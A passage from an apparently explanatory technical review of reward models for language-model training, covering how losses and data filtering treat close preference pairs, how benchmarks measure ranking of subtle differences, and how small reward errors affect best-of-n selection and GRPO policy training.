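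In a repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 training pairs, NormBT raised reasoning accuracy by 5.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.1. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In a single run with Gemma, gradient clipping, a standard technique that caps very large updates, improved reasoning about half as much as NormBT did. On RM-Bench, a test built around subtle differences, NormBT raised overall accuracy from 57.9% to 59.0%, but accuracy on code stayed at 50%, no better than guessing.

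Xie and colleagues argue that the size of an update should depend only on the prediction error. In a linear model with fixed features, there is a good reason for it to depend on the distance between the two responses' features too. When the features are nearly the same, the label provides little information about the model's weights, so a small update is appropriate. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the unweighted loss uses a large set of labels as efficiently as possible. Reweighting the pairs would give the same model weights with unlimited data, but noisier estimates with limited data.

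In the style example, the true gap of the similar pair is only 0.02, so its label is almost random, and NormBT multiplies its effect by more than seven. For the two programs, the same multiplication would increase the effect of a reliable label. NormBT can help real networks because their representations change during training and because training is short. Xie and colleagues made one pass through the data after removing pairs with identical ratings, and they warn that the method may amplify noise in datasets with many near-duplicates.

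### Filtering out small margins

Other researchers recommend the opposite. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, train a reward model on all the pairs. They then rank the pairs by the size of the predicted margin, which they call the preference difference, discard those with the smallest margins and train a new reward model on the rest.

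Their argument starts from the fact that most pairs have only one label. Suppose a share p of annotators would prefer the first response. Averaged over many labels, the loss would be

−p × log σ(m) − (1 − p) × log σ(−m).

With a single label for the first response, it is −log σ(m). Because log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m, the two losses differ by (1 − p) × m. Lin and colleagues square this difference, average it over the dataset and write the result as

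mean squared error = (average of (1 − p)²) × (average of m²).

The first average equals Var(p) + (1 − mean(p))². It is small when preferences are strong and similar in strength, so they conclude that such pairs make better training data.

The product of two averages is correct only if (1 − p)² and m² are uncorrelated. But Lin and colleagues estimate p as σ(m), so the two are closely related. Keeping them together, each pair contributes σ(−m)² × m²:

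| Predicted margin | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 1.3 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.001 |

The closest pairs contribute almost nothing to this calculation, because when two scores are equal, the loss is the same whichever label the annotator gives. The calculation therefore doesn't support removing them. A better argument for removing them is based on the update. For a close pair, σ(−m) is about ½, so a single label pushes the scores apart with moderate force in a largely random direction.

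The experiments are more persuasive than the derivation. Lin and colleagues kept between 40% and 90% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, choosing either those with the largest margins or a random selection. They trained a reward model on each subset, used it to train a language model by reinforcement learning, and had GPT-4 compare the language model's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. The table gives the win rates for each method at its best proportion.

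| Language model | All pairs | Random selection | Largest margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion parameters | 64.8% | 61.5% (kept 70%) | 69.9% (kept 40%) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 80.1% | 80.5% (kept 40%) | 89.8% (kept 60%) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 64.3% | 68.8% (kept 60%) | 75.0% (kept 50%) |

Each win rate comes from 512 comparisons, so its standard error is about 2 points. Choosing the best of several proportions also makes the results look better than they would in a new test. Discarding 40% of the pairs at random raised Mistral's win rate by 4.5 points, which suggests some of the variation is chance. Even so, filtering by margin beat the best random selection by more than 6 points for every model. It also raised the win rate from 66.8% to 73.6% for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

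The filtered reward models had higher "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that a model gives to the annotators' choices, but they didn't rank test pairs more accurately than the others. Calibrated accuracy can rise when the margins grow, even if no ranking changes.

### What different pairs teach

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested how useful pairs with different preference strengths were for training. They measured the strength of each HH-RLHF training pair by its average margin across ten reward models, counting a margin as negative when the models favoured the rejected response. They then sorted the pairs by margin, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group.

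- The two lowest groups, with negative margins, produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation pairs.
- The next two groups, with margins around zero, produced models that were right about half the time.
- The other six groups produced useful models, but the group with the strongest preferences didn't produce the best one.

Wang and colleagues attribute the last result to overfitting. Pairs with strong preferences often follow simple patterns, and the training loss on these pairs quickly fell towards zero while the validation loss rose. A reward model trained only on obvious choices can therefore learn superficial cues.

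Reversing the labels in the two lowest groups made them useful for training, which supports the view that many of those labels were wrong. But the test is somewhat circular. The groups were low because their labels contradicted what the ten models had learned from the whole dataset, so we would expect a model trained only on those labels to disagree with the other pairs.

Despite the result for margins around zero, close pairs can help in a mixed dataset when other pairs show which qualities are good, as the ties did in Liu and colleagues' simulation.

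Wang and colleagues kept the close pairs and softened their labels. Their loss gives the original label a weight of 1 − α and the opposite label a weight of α, as the loss for graded labels does. With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2, so training no longer pushes the scores apart indefinitely. Wang and colleagues also added a margin term to the loss and used the resulting reward model to train a language model with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judged this language model's answers more harmless than the baseline's in 69% of comparisons and less harmless in 7%. It judged them more helpful in 24% and less helpful in 16%.

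### Putting the strength into the loss

Margin terms use information about how strongly annotators prefer a response. Xie and colleagues give the version that the developers of Llama 2 used in 2023:

loss = −log σ(m − M),

where M is larger for stronger preferences. The factor σ(−m) in the update becomes σ(M − m). If the model predicts a margin of 1 for two pairs, a pair with M = 0 gets a factor of 0.27, as before, and a pair with M = 2 gets 0.73. The model therefore keeps working on the clear pair until its scores are further apart.

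Adding a margin term M hardly changes the loss for a close pair, because M is near zero. Close pairs stay in the dataset, but clear pairs get larger updates, so close pairs have relatively less influence. Unlike softened labels, margin terms don't limit how far apart the scores of a close pair can move, because the loss keeps falling as the score difference m grows beyond M.

The evidence on whether margins help is mixed. Wang and colleagues based M on the average margin their ten models predicted, and report that adding it to all the pairs improved validation accuracy. (Their printed formula puts M outside the logarithm, where it would not affect training, so this is presumably a misprint.) But with the margin alone, the language model won 22% and lost 6% of the comparisons on harmlessness, and won 21% and lost 21% on helpfulness. When they reversed the labels of the lowest 10% of pairs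 and used no margin, it won 66% on harmlessness, so correcting or softening labels probably accounts for most of the improvement.

Xie and colleagues took M from the difference between the ratings in Unified-Feedback. They also tested a version that multiplies the ordinary loss by M, which almost removes pairs with similar ratings. These are the average scores on RewardBench:

| Loss | Gemma | Llama |
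|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 72.3% | 74.7% |
| Margin inside the loss | 71.2% | 74.2% |
| Loss multiplied by the margin | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Softened labels, α = 0.1 | 70.0% | 74.4% |
| NormBT | 73.6% | 77.0% |

The paper prints 75.2% for the Llama baseline, but its four category scores average 74.7%. Changing the random seed could produce differences about as large as those between the baseline and the margin methods. Xie and colleagues suggest that noisy ratings may explain why the margins sometimes hurt performance. They softened the labels with the same α for every pair, so this test doesn't show the effect of softening only the close pairs' labels.

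A margin can also come from the reward model itself. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, train reward models to judge how well a language model plays a character. Their reward model keeps its ability to predict text, and they set

M = log(probability of the chosen response) − log(probability of the rejected response).

M is positive when the model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one, and negative when it assigns a lower one. A positive M makes the update larger. With equal scores, M = 2 gives a factor of 0.88 and M = −2 gives 0.12, so labels have less influence when they disagree with the model's text predictions. As written, the formula adds up log probabilities over all the words, so a longer rejected response tends to increase M regardless of its quality.

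Fang and colleagues trained on fewer than 5,000 labelled pairs for each of two criteria and tested on 2,000 pairs, half of them with characters absent from training. The table gives agreement with human labels:

| Training method | Knowledge of the character | Attractiveness of the character |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| With the margin | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| With the margin and continued text-prediction training | 68.6% | 66.4% |

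The gains are much larger than in the other margin experiments, but the baseline was barely better than guessing, and for unfamiliar characters it was right only 51% to 52% of the time. The results show that an adaptive margin can help with a small, subjective dataset, but Fang and colleagues measured accuracy over all pairs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it helps on close pairs in particular.

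They also enlarged the training set by having the model select unlabelled pairs. For pairs with low confidence, they made the rejected response worse, for example by removing a character's gestures and tone. This makes the pair easier and its label more reliable, but the model no longer learns the original distinction from it. When they started from 4,800 labelled pairs, average accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.1% after two rounds and fell back to 61.3% after four.

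### The cost of filtering

A filter based on predicted margins can remove the labels that would correct the model's errors. In the style example, the model treats 0.56 units of correctness as offsetting one unit of style. If one answer is a unit plainer and 0.56 units more correct, the predicted margin is almost zero, so the filter discards the pair. But the true gap is 0.36, and 59% of annotators would choose the plainer answer. Training on enough such labels would lower the model's style weight, which is too high.

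If the filter left only pairs in which style and correctness rise together in fixed proportion, no number of labels could correct the weights, as in the earlier example. Real data would usually contain some clear pairs in which the two conflict, so less information would be lost.

The same risk applies to the two programs that differ by one letter. A linear scoring head can't give very different scores to nearly identical representations unless its weights are very large, so the predicted margin will usually be small even though only one program works. Lin and colleagues' filter would tend to discard this pair, while NormBT would give it more weight. The filter's formula also ignores which response the annotator preferred, so it keeps pairs where the model scores the rejected response much higher.

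Some of their own data suggest that a small predicted margin often doesn't mean a small difference. They had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest margins, at least 10 of the 12 judgments agreed about 60% of the time. GPT-4 can repeat the same mistake 12 times, and its judgments matched fewer than half of the original labels in this group. But many of these pairs evidently contained a difference that GPT-4 detected consistently and the reward model did not.

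Lin and colleagues report similar accuracy before and after filtering, but only across all test pairs combined. Filtering could have improved the ranking of clear pairs and worsened the ranking of close ones without changing overall accuracy. This makes filtering risky for a reward model that will mostly compare good answers with slightly better ones. A developer could first collect several careful labels for a sample of the pairs with small margins. If annotators agree, the reward model is missing a difference they can see and needs more training on such pairs. If they split evenly, softened labels or ties would record that the responses are about equally good, while filtering would discard that information.

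## How well do reward models rank close pairs in tests?

Average accuracy can hide errors on close pairs, so the most direct evidence comes from tests that sort pairs by how different the responses are.

### Accuracy by strength of preference

Meta published an early breakdown of this kind in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators chose the better of two responses and then rated how much better it was. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested each on new pairs from its own category. The table shows how often each model agreed with the annotators.

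| Rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On the closest pairs, both models did only slightly better than chance. *Llama 2* attributes the drop in accuracy on closer pairs to subjective judgments and nuanced details, and argues that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the language model. A rough calculation supports this. If the four groups had true gaps of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and every label was correct, choosing the response the helpfulness model prefers would lose an average of about 0.39, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.05 in value per pair. The loss would be smallest on the closest pairs, even though the model ranks them least accurately.

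The HelpSteer series also records preference strength. For the third version (*HelpSteer3-Preference*), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people rate each pair on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction. They kept the three ratings that agreed best and rounded the average. They excluded pairs that came to zero from reward model training.

Ratings of general, science and code prompts, all from one vendor, cluster around "better", while ratings of multilingual prompts, from another vendor, cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. "Slightly better" may therefore mean a different gap in quality in different datasets, so it is risky to compare accuracy at a given preference strength across them.

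*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI caregiver agents, finds a similar decline for language models that act as judges. The judge's preference matched the majority view of three people on 81.3% of 400 pairs. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.64 overall and 0.78 for an easier comparison in which most annotators agreed with each other.

People also agree with each other less on close pairs, so a fairer test compares the judge with a person. *STATe-of-Thoughts* did this for persuasive arguments by removing one annotator at a time and comparing how well the judge and the removed person agreed with the remaining annotators. In 82% to 86% of comparisons, the judge agreed with them at least as well as the removed person did. This held whether the judge had rated the arguments as close or far apart, so it did no worse than people on close pairs.

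Accuracy doesn't necessarily show the same decline when the two responses resemble each other. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports accuracy on human preferences between similar responses, and separately on all pairs with English prompts. InternLM2-20B-Reward was less accurate on the similar pairs (59.3%) than on the English ones (63.1%), but Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was slightly more accurate on the similar pairs (62.9% versus 61.7%). One likely reason is that some of a model's errors cancel when it compares similar responses.

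### When the label may be wrong

Even a perfect reward model would disagree with incorrect labels. Suppose a share q of the labels are correct, the model ranks a share a of the pairs correctly, and the two make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q).

The helpfulness model's 54.7% on the closest pairs is consistent with very different abilities:

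| Share of labels that are correct | Share of pairs the model ranks correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 55% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 60% | 74% |
| 55% | 97% |

The model may be nearly useless on these pairs or nearly perfect. The formula can also overstate the model's ability, because one trained on the same annotators' choices may learn to repeat their mistakes. And if two responses are equally good, neither label is correct.

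People also disagree with some labels from AI systems. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to score responses on a five-point scale and, to keep the test difficult, included only pairs whose scores differed by less than 2.5. On a sample of 200 pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4's order 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with GPT-4 more often on helpfulness, at 83.8%. It may have judged more consistently than the annotators or shared GPT-4's preferences.

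Developers can also use a reward model to look for bad labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several public datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the chosen response received the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. A disagreement marks a pair worth checking, but it doesn't show whether the label or the score is wrong.

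*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a standard Bradley–Terry model on HelpSteer2 and tested it on RewardBench. The model made 433 errors, and its margin in favour of the wrong response averaged 3.8. That margin corresponds to 98% confidence, so many of the errors were not near ties in the model's own scores.

A model that also learned from preference strength made 282 errors, with an average margin of 0.5. Making fewer errors is a clear improvement, but the smaller margins are harder to interpret because the second model's scores may be on a smaller scale.

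### Tests built around subtle errors

If one response contains a verifiable mistake, the correct ranking doesn't depend on an annotator's taste. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one changes "superposition" to "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer answer with the same mistake.

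The first two answers are almost identical in wording but may be far apart in value, like the two programs that differed by one letter. RM-Bench therefore tests whether a model can detect a small difference in the text. It doesn't directly test whether the model can rank two responses that are almost equally good.

For factual questions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a correct answer, prompted it to insert errors, and had people check both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several GPT-4o answers and used known answers and unit tests to pick a correct one and an incorrect one. In each safety pair, one response refuses the request and the other answers it. The test has 1,327 prompts in total.

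They then produced three versions of every response: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings and other formatting. This gives nine comparisons for each prompt:

- In three "normal" comparisons, both responses have the same style.
- In three "easy" comparisons, the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted.
- In three "hard" comparisons, the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted.

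Random guessing would be right half the time. When the benchmark came out in October 2024, the best model scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, averaging 70.1%. On the hard comparisons in mathematics and code, it scored only 28.4% and 30.7%. The model was giving style more weight than correctness there, since a model that simply couldn't tell the answers apart would have scored about 50%.

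Wang and colleagues measured the effect of length with two reward models, one trained on English data and one on multilingual data. When both responses were concise, the models chose the correct one 84.6% and 84.7% of the time. When the wrong response was the detailed version instead, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's to 78.3%. The two models were equally good at detecting the mistakes, but the English model rewarded length more.

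*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lowers the success rate of guessing to 25% by giving the model four responses, only one of them correct. Most of the 1,865 prompts came from real users and were previously unreleased. In one category, the response has to obey a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u, and a program checks whether it does. The top model in the paper's results chose the correct response for 66.3% of these prompts. If its three comparisons between the correct response and the wrong ones were independent, that would correspond to a pairwise accuracy of about 87%, because 0.87³ ≈ 0.66.

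A separate set of 102 prompts tests ties. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven equally correct answers. The score depends partly on whether every correct answer beats every incorrect one, and on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model that gives red 3.0, green 2.6 and brown 1.0 meets both conditions, because green beats brown by 1.6 and red beats green by only 0.4. If green scored 1.8, both correct answers would still beat brown, but the model would fail the second condition.

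### Recent scores

In June 2026, *Skill-RM* compared its own judges, which apply evaluation criteria through an "agent skill", with earlier reward models. Its table also includes JudgeBench, whose pairs test factual and logical correctness. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes JudgeBench as 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses and 270 pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet responses. A scalar model outputs a score without first writing any text.

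| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Scalar | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Skill-RM, 27 billion | Judge | 85.0% | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| Skill-RM, 122 billion | Judge | 82.9% | 84.2% | 85.2% |
| RM-R1, 32 billion | Judge | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.1% |

An earlier Skywork model, also based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, led RM-Bench at its launch with 70.1%. The increase to 92.8% shows that a fairly small scalar model can rank most of these pairs correctly, so scoring each response separately was not the main obstacle.

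But public tests can overstate progress. Wang and colleagues point out that in the original RewardBench, correct mathematical answers appeared in a box while incorrect ones followed a heading, so a model could tell them apart by format. Leading models had scored above 95% on that benchmark, but Malik and colleagues found they scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. Some of that drop comes from choosing among four responses instead of two.

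### Judges that compare or reason

A judge that reads both responses together can directly compare the parts that differ. Some judges also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict or score.

Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model and a reasoning model on the same multilingual data. The reasoning model writes a critique and then gives a score. These are their results on RM-Bench:

| Category | Scalar model | Reasoning model |
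|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.2% | 77.2% |
| Mathematics | 82.4% | 91.9% |
| Code | 66.8% | 74.7% |
| Safety | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| Hard comparisons in all categories | 80.0% | 75.1% |
| Overall | 82.4% | 84.2% |

Reasoning helped most where the model could work through the problem and find the mistake, but it didn't make the model less sensitive to style. The two models were built on different language models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. However, *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found a similar pattern. Scalar classifiers led its overall ranking, but most were right on only about 70% of the mathematical reasoning tasks, while generative judges reached more than 90%.

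Wang and colleagues estimate that reasoning also takes more than 100 times as much computation per score. Averaging 32 scores raised the reasoning model's overall accuracy from 84.2% to 85.5%, but took 32 times the computation of a single reasoning score.

*CAMEL* (2026) reduces computation by reasoning only about difficult pairs. Its judge first gives an immediate verdict. If the probabilities of the two possible verdicts are close, the judge reasons about the pair and decides again. With 14 billion parameters, it averaged 82.9% on three benchmarks, 3.2% above the best earlier model. Because the judge doesn't reconsider confident verdicts, this method can't correct confident mistakes like those in *Beyond Binary Preferences*.

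Reading both responses together introduces order bias. When *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) swapped the order of the responses, the verdict changed on 0.2% of items for a scalar reward model and on 21.9% for a generative judge of the same size. The scalar model was also more accurate on average.

If a judge changes its verdict when the order of two responses is swapped, at most one of the two verdicts is right. A judge that does this on 21.9% of pairs therefore can't average more than about 89% accuracy over both orders, even if it is right on all the other pairs.

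Order bias should mainly affect pairs that the judge considers close. If the judge's log-odds in favour of a response are m without any position effect, and coming first adds a bonus b, then the log-odds are m + b when the response comes first and m − b when it comes second. Swapping the order changes the verdict only if m is smaller in magnitude than b. Averaging the two log-odds gives m, so running the judge in both orders removes a constant bias but takes twice the compute.

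A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the judge found the mistake. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that training judges only on whether their verdicts were right didn't teach them a reliable notion of code correctness. Judges that were also rewarded when their reasons agreed with human reasons did better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

### Does pairwise accuracy predict later results?

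Pairwise accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although mistakes on close pairs do less harm. It still predicts best-of-n results fairly well. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven evaluations and used 113 reward models to choose among them. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of the responses it selected was 0.87. The models varied widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, so the result is weaker evidence for using the score to choose between two good models.

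Label quality also matters. *Cheems* (2025) used 26 reward models to choose among 32 responses in Chinese and English tasks. Accuracy on human-labelled test pairs predicted the results better than accuracy on pairs labelled by GPT-4o.

Benchmarks predicted best-of-n results much less well for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 between its own ranking of reward models and their best-of-n performance, and two other benchmarks reached 0.09. All the rank correlations it reports are multiples of 1/35, which suggests it compared just six models, so these numbers are very uncertain.

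Accuracy predicts results less well when developers use the reward model for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models. Very inaccurate reward models produced worse language models, but those scoring between 49.8% and 68.5% on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained.

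Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench accuracy and later performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. But they used only four reward models, and the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

The results from Wang and colleagues show how far accuracy and usefulness can diverge. They used three reward models to train a language model that initially scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests:

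| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest language model of the three. But each run used prompts from its own reward model's training data, so the multilingual model's prompts may have been less relevant to Arena Hard. The English reward model's preference for longer answers may also have raised its language model's score if the graders preferred longer answers too.

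Malik and colleagues recommend that developers take the training recipe of the reward model that scores highest in tests and apply it to the language model they intend to improve, rather than simply adopting that reward model. They also cite evidence that the variance of a reward model's scores affects training.

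## What do small reward errors do when responses are selected or a policy is trained?

Best-of-n selection picks the response with the highest of n scores, so it favours both good responses and ones the reward model overrates. Policy training uses the scores thousands of times, so even a small error can do a lot of harm if it keeps pushing the language model in the same direction.

### Best-of-n with random errors

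Suppose the true rewards of the responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation t, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with standard deviation s to each. (An error shared by all the responses doesn't affect their comparison, so s covers only the error that varies between them.) The scores then have standard deviation √(t² + s²), and the highest of n scores is on average m√(t² + s²) above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables, about 1.77 for n = 16.

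Only part of this excess is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that under these assumptions a share t²/(t² + s²) of it comes from the true reward and the rest from error. Multiplying the two expressions gives

expected true gain = m × t² / √(t² + s²).

A perfect reward model would gain m × t. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that this is the best possible result when rewards are normally distributed. The next table uses n = 16 and s = 1. It includes the share of random pairs that the reward model would rank correctly, because *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) relates pairwise accuracy to lost reward under the same assumptions.

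| Spread of true rewards, t | Pairwise accuracy | Rise in score | Possible true gain | Actual true gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 1.77 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 75% | 2.50 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 90% | 5.58 | 5.30 | 5.03 | 0.27 |

When the candidates are nearly equal, the selected response scores 1.77 above average, but its true value is only 0.018 above average, so 99% of the apparent improvement is error. Selection achieves 10% of the possible gain, compared with 71% when t = 1. The value lost is still smaller than at t = 1 because, as with a choice between two options, there was little to gain.

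Drawing more candidates hardly helps. With 1,000 responses, m is about 3.24, and the gain at t = 0.1 is 0.032. With a perfect reward model, choosing between just two responses would give a gain of 0.056. The gain may be larger if the candidates also resemble each other in wording and style, since their errors may then be similar and s smaller.

### When a longer shortlist does harm

Under this formula, the true gain never falls as n grows, but in practice it sometimes does. In the GSM8K example, the share of correct answers rose and then fell. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this difference to the largest errors. With n = 64, almost half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of the score distribution, and that 1% has little effect on average pairwise accuracy.

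They assume that true rewards have an upper limit and work out what happens as n grows:

- With normal errors, the selected response keeps improving towards the best possible one.
- With Laplace errors, which are more often large, the improvement levels off.
- With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are more common still, the result eventually returns to that of a random choice. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error.
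- With normal errors that are largest for the worst responses, the result can end up below that of a random choice.

In one of their simulations, the true reward fell with larger n even though the reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

Gui and colleagues also tested 13 reward models on five tasks with verifiable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on the same code-generation task, the top-scoring eighth of the responses contained a smaller share of correct answers than the whole set. With three of those reward models, selection was harmful from the start, and choosing the top-scoring of 32 responses produced a correct program 8 to 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random.

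The failures were rare but serious. Limiting n, with the limit chosen on one part of the labelled data and tested on another, raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and 0.9 points across all 65. Choosing the limit requires responses of known quality, which are easier to get for code than for essays.

### What a baseline removes from an update

Policy-gradient methods train a language model by sampling responses and making the better ones more likely. For a sampled response y, the update is proportional to

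(score − baseline) × ∇log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability of the response and ∇log π(y) is the change in the parameters that raises its logarithm fastest. The baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on the sampled response. Averaged over all responses, its contribution is

baseline × Σ π(y) × ∇log π(y) = baseline × ∇Σ π(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged.

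It can, however, change the variance. Suppose a language model has two possible responses, each with probability ½, and a single parameter, the log-odds of the first. Then ∇log π is ½ for the first response and −½ for the second. The true rewards are 100.5 and 100.0, and the baseline is the average of the two scores.

| Scores | Updates without baseline | Updates with baseline | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
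| Exact: 100.5 and 100.0 | 50.25 or −50.00 | 0.125 or 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Both 5 too high: 105.5 and 105.0 | 52.75 or −52.50 | 0.125 or 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Second 0.7 too high: 100.5 and 100.7 | 50.25 or −50.35 | −0.05 or −0.05 | −0.05 |

Without a baseline, each update is hundreds of times larger than the average update, and its direction depends on which response the model drew. With a baseline and exact scores, every update makes the first response more likely. The baseline also removes the shared error of 5 from each update, but it can't remove the option-specific error of 0.7. In the last row, every update makes the better response less likely.

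Developers usually estimate the baseline from several responses to the same prompt. The leave-one-out method, RLOO, subtracts the average score of the other responses. Another common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the average of the whole group. Murphy shows that the two results differ only by a factor of J/(J − 1) for J responses. With four responses, the factor is 4/3, which has the same effect as a slightly different learning rate.

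### Dividing by the spread of the scores

GRPO has a second step. After subtracting the average, it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose four responses are equally good, and the small differences between their scores are all error:

| Score | Score minus average | After division |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.0025 | −0.17 |
| 1.02 | 0.0175 | 1.18 |
| 0.98 | −0.0225 | −1.52 |
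| 1.01 | 0.0075 | 0.51 |

Four responses with scores of 1, 3, −1 and 2 would get the same advantages, although those scores are 100 times further apart. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the noise into a full-sized training signal. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference, so one response always gets 1 and the other −1.

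Dividing an advantage by the time step also enlarges signal and error together, but by the same factor everywhere. GRPO divides by a different number for each prompt, which gives prompts with closely clustered scores more influence relative to the others. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division, not the baseline, as the step that changes what training optimises.

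The effect of dividing by the standard deviation depends on the kind of reward. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied mathematical problems where a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. With these rewards, the division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.33 with one correct answer and 0.5 with four, so the weights differ by a factor of only about 1.5. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues removed both the division and a separate adjustment for response length, and report that the model used fewer tokens without losing reasoning performance. Because they removed both together, this result doesn't show the separate effect of the division.

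A reward model's scores can be much closer together than 0 and 1. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat each score as the true reward plus noise. They conclude that dividing by the standard deviation of the scores helps when score differences are reliable and harms when the scores are noisy and close together.

They tested this by training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 user prompts, with eight responses per prompt and a Bradley–Terry style reward model. Removing the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on creative-writing prompts from Arena Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%. In mathematics, with exact 0-or-1 rewards, removing it made little difference. This fits the explanation, but each result comes from a single training run. When the reward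 also included a bonus for diversity, removing the division raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.5 points but lowered the creative-writing win rate by 0.9 points.

Other results are mixed too. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally hurt final performance on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items. In one version, the reward was the share of people who had named the item. If only one of 40 people had named it and no other response in the group matched anyone's, the division made that single vote count as much as all 40 would have. One training run with this reward became unstable after about 850 steps. A different model, trained with a control on length, had no such trouble, and the division improved its results, so the paper treats the 40-fold amplification as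 a worst case.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image generators with reward models that gave similar images almost the same score. Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores magnified small biases in them. The scores kept rising, but images became unnaturally dark with one reward model and oversaturated with another. Replacing the scores with win rates from a model that compares two images at a time raised the overall result on their own benchmark by 5.84%.

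Replacing scores with win rates doesn't shrink the training signal when images are equally good. With the win rates implied by the four scores in the table, the advantages after division would be −0.45, 1.34, −1.34 and 0.45. The method can help only if the comparisons are more accurate than the scores, as Wang and colleagues argue they are for similar images. They also note that shrinking or clipping the advantages would slow the drift without removing the bias that causes it.

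### Accurate scores that are too close together

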